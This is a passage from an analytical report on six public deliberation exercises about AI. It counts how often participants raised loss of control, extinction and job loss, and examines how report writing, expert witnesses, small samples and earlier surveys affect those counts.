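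| Meta's 2023 forum | Bias, loss of privacy, false information, emotional reliance | Possibly job loss | None | None | Nobody on record | None requested |

"None" describes the published record, which includes little of what people said at Meta's forum.

### Two exercises or five

On the strict reading, a mention counts only if it most naturally refers to loss of control and appears in the exercise's main report or in an account written at the time. On the broad reading, later recollections also count, as do ambiguous remarks that someone worried about loss of control might well have made.

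| Number of exercises, out of six | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control came up | 2 | 5 |
| Participants raised it first | 1 | 5 |
| Organisers raised it first | 1 | 0 |
| Extinction came up | 0 | 2 |
| Recommendations named either risk | 0 | 0 |

The RSA's jury counts on both readings because of two of the jurors' questions, and the People's Panel because of the summit recording.

The ICO's juries are the first case where the total depends on whether weak evidence is accepted. The only record of jurors worrying about robots is a later, secondhand recollection. Accepting it gives a total of three, which is probably the best single figure.

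The other two cases are weaker. The Royal Society participants feared losing skills and relinquishing control, and the Biometrics Council member used the boiled frog analogy. Both could be about a society that has handed over too much to machines and can't take it back, but they could just as easily be about overuse of smartphones and cameras.

For the People's Panel, the strict and broad readings differ only in who raised the risk. On the strict reading, organisers raised it, because the first dated mention is in the summit recording. On the broad reading, participants raised it, if we accept Connected by Data's recollection that some members started out afraid of robots.

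### Extinction

No participant in any of the six published records clearly says that AI might kill everyone. The closest remark is the RSA juror's ambiguous question about the Terminator.

The People's Panel is the other case on the broad reading, because a possible "existential" threat was discussed at the summit. The term usually covers extinction, but it also covers other disasters from which humanity could never recover.

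The count excludes Stephen Hawking's warning, quoted in the publicity for the ICO jurors' documentary, because it could mean war or tyranny as well as extinction. Including it would raise the broad total to three. The count also excludes the panel's request about weapons of mass destruction, because the request doesn't suggest that nobody would survive.

No exercise made a recommendation about loss of control or extinction, but only four could have, because the Royal Society and Meta never asked participants to write recommendations. Two of those four made a recommendation about job losses.

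### What gets into a report

A clear mention in a report is good evidence that somebody raised the risk, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that nobody did. If a report quoted one remark in 50, chosen at random, a worry raised once would have a 2% chance of appearing. It would have to be raised about 35 times to have an even chance.

Report writers like vivid remarks, which may be why the RSA printed its Terminator question twice. A strange or frightening comment might therefore be more likely to appear in a report than another complaint about data sharing, but it might be less likely to appear if the writer thinks it is a joke or off the subject.

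Ipsos MORI acknowledges this problem and aims to convey strength of feeling rather than numbers. It adds that a frequently repeated idea can hide what is driving people's views, and that a minority view may turn out to be an important new trend. By that standard, one well-argued question about machines changing their ethics could matter more than 20 mentions of self-checkouts, though it wouldn't show that the concern was common.

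Report writers also interpret the discussions they describe. In its executive summary, the RSA presents the jury as calming, but elsewhere it quotes a juror who had "more questions and uncertainty because we learnt more". Both may be true, since the juror doesn't say what the new questions were. But someone who read only the summary would learn only about the people who felt calmer.

The ICO's jurors entered their answers in a digital survey tool, and facilitators took notes. The interim report quotes those answers in fragments, often only two or three words long, such as "reduce costs". These fragments show well why jurors wanted an explanation from a hiring system. But unrelated fears had almost no chance to appear in them, because jurors were replying to questions about explanations and confidence in AI decisions.

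The organisers of the People's Panel and Meta's forum could settle much of this by publishing their transcripts, with names removed, so that readers can see what came before each remark.

### How experts shape what jurors discuss

A risk may not come up because participants didn't care about it, or because the design of the exercise gave them little reason to mention it. Evidence on expert witnesses helps to distinguish between these explanations. In Kennedy and colleagues' one-day jury, new criteria about dependence on technology appeared after a talk on that subject. There are more examples from the RSA's jury, though the RSA did not set out to measure the effect of witnesses.

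An employment lawyer told those jurors that a recruiter's judgement can change with the time of day, while AI "doesn't get tired, sick or distracted". Some jurors then spoke in favour of hiring software and, according to the RSA, cited the lawyer's examples about timing and mood. On policing, the academic Marion Oswald asked jurors whether the data in a risk assessment tool was relevant and how anyone could challenge its results. The jurors' questions about postcodes and overruling the tool were similar to hers.

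They also asked whether the tool would replace custody officers, a question Oswald had not put to them. People can still raise their own subjects when witnesses give them one to discuss, particularly subjects as familiar as jobs.

The RSA reports that citizens "share similar concerns to experts", and that several experts felt the public had validated their work by asking about accountability, transparency and explainability. Jurors asked about these ideas after exploring them in expert talks followed by small-group discussion, so their questions are poor evidence that the public had arrived at the same priorities independently. The questions do show that jurors understood the issues and thought them worth pursuing.

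The Royal Society's dialogue shows the influence can be smaller. Organisers taught participants about statistical stereotyping with the example of a system that recognised white faces better because it had learned mostly from photos of white people. Ipsos MORI says participants were already worried, without prompting, that machines would label people wrongly. The lesson gave them a clearer explanation of how this could happen.

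### Silence by choice or by design

Loss of control came up roughly where we would expect if its absence from some exercises was due to their design, that is, where participants could talk about AI in general. The Royal Society's, the RSA's and the ICO's exercises and the People's Panel all began with a general discussion of AI or machine learning, and loss of control came up most clearly in three of these four. The Biometrics Council and Meta's forum were about narrower subjects from the start, and neither has a clear case of it.

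This is weak evidence because there were only six exercises. If three of the six were picked at random, all three would come from that group of four one time in five. The Council was also about a different technology, one that a person operates, so the chance to talk generally was not the only difference.

The Royal Society's dialogue does not fit this explanation well. Its participants had time to discuss learning machines in general, pictured robots, and talked about jobs without being asked. Yet there is no clear remark from them about machines escaping control.

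Some participants may still have believed in the danger. If the 73 people in the dialogues and evening groups had matched the British Science Association's survey from the same year, about 26 of them would have seen AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Agreeing with a survey statement is easier than interrupting a group discussion of cancer screening or driverless cars to raise the subject. The worry may have been common but not pressing, or people may have felt silly mentioning it.

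Ipsos MORI's own survey suggests another reason. Only 3% of respondents chose the machine as the party that should bear most responsibility if machine learning went wrong, and most named an organisation or a person. The dialogue's participants likewise didn't accept that a machine could be held responsible for its decisions. When people who think this way hear a frightening story about AI, they will ask who built the AI, who owns it and who will pay. These are sensible questions, but they bring the discussion back to everyday control.

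Participants could already have come across the idea of rebellious machines. Among survey respondents who had heard of at least one use of machine learning, 21% had heard about it through entertainment, which included science fiction.

On the strict reading, participants raised job loss themselves in three exercises (the Royal Society's, the RSA's and the People's Panel) and loss of control in one. Participants also kept returning to jobs after facilitators had tried to move on, and there is no sign that they did so with loss of control. The design of the exercises can't explain all of that difference, and many participants do seem to have cared more about their work than about loss of control.

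The design of the juries and dialogues more easily explains what happened after someone raised loss of control. In the three clearest cases, participants mostly heard reassurance, from the RSA's briefing, the ICO jurors' documentary and speakers at the AI Fringe. None of these records describes a session in which one specialist argued that loss of control was a real danger, another disagreed, and participants questioned both, although the juries held sessions like this on accuracy and explanations. The lack of recommendations on loss of control therefore doesn't show that participants considered the risk and dismissed it.

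### A small and connected group

These six exercises are included because they are well known, and they are not a random sample of all public deliberations on AI. Five were British, and four had finished their main work before ChatGPT made conversations with AI common.

Even a random sample of six would say little about the rest. If two of six randomly chosen exercises had discussed loss of control, the true share among all such exercises could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4% and 78%. If none of the six had discussed extinction, the true share could still be as high as 46%. (These are 95% confidence intervals.)

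The exercises were also not independent of each other. A Royal Society adviser explained AI to the RSA's jurors, and the ICO took part in the RSA's last session before holding its own juries. The ICO also advised the Biometrics Council, whose facilitators later ran the People's Panel. Some of the agreement may come from a small network of British organisations that shared ideas about which questions were worth asking.

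Counting each exercise once also gives the 11 members of the People's Panel the same weight as Meta's 1,545 participants. This is a reasonable way to measure how often organisers allowed for discussion of a risk, but a bad way to estimate how many people worry about it.

### Earlier research on data and robots

Before its dialogue, Ipsos MORI reviewed earlier research on public attitudes to new technology, much of it British and some of it based on its own dialogues. It found that people's concerns about data science centred on how organisations collect and combine data, whether computers make better decisions than humans, whether it is right to sort people into groups, and how much control a computer can or should have.

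The last of these resembles passive loss of control, but it is mainly about which decisions to delegate. The list looks much like the concerns raised in the six exercises, and it does not include loss of control as a separate item. The comparison is limited because the same company carried out much of the research, and because the review dates from 2017 and was more about data than AI.

The review also found that people often used "slippery slope" arguments, in which one acceptable use of a technology leads to others they never agreed to. In a 2014 dialogue about linking government data, participants feared it would end in a single "super database". The boiled frog analogy and the fear of a police state follow the same reasoning. Members of the public may find this the easiest way to express a worry about the distant future. The outcome they fear usually involves a government or a company.

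Earlier surveys also show that people's views depend on the example they are given. In 2014, 72% of people supported using robots for military or security purposes, but only 53% supported unmanned planes in military operations. In Ipsos MORI's 2016 survey, more people saw risk than benefit in military robots that make their own decisions. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the later result is consistent with people being more wary when they are told that the machine will decide for itself.
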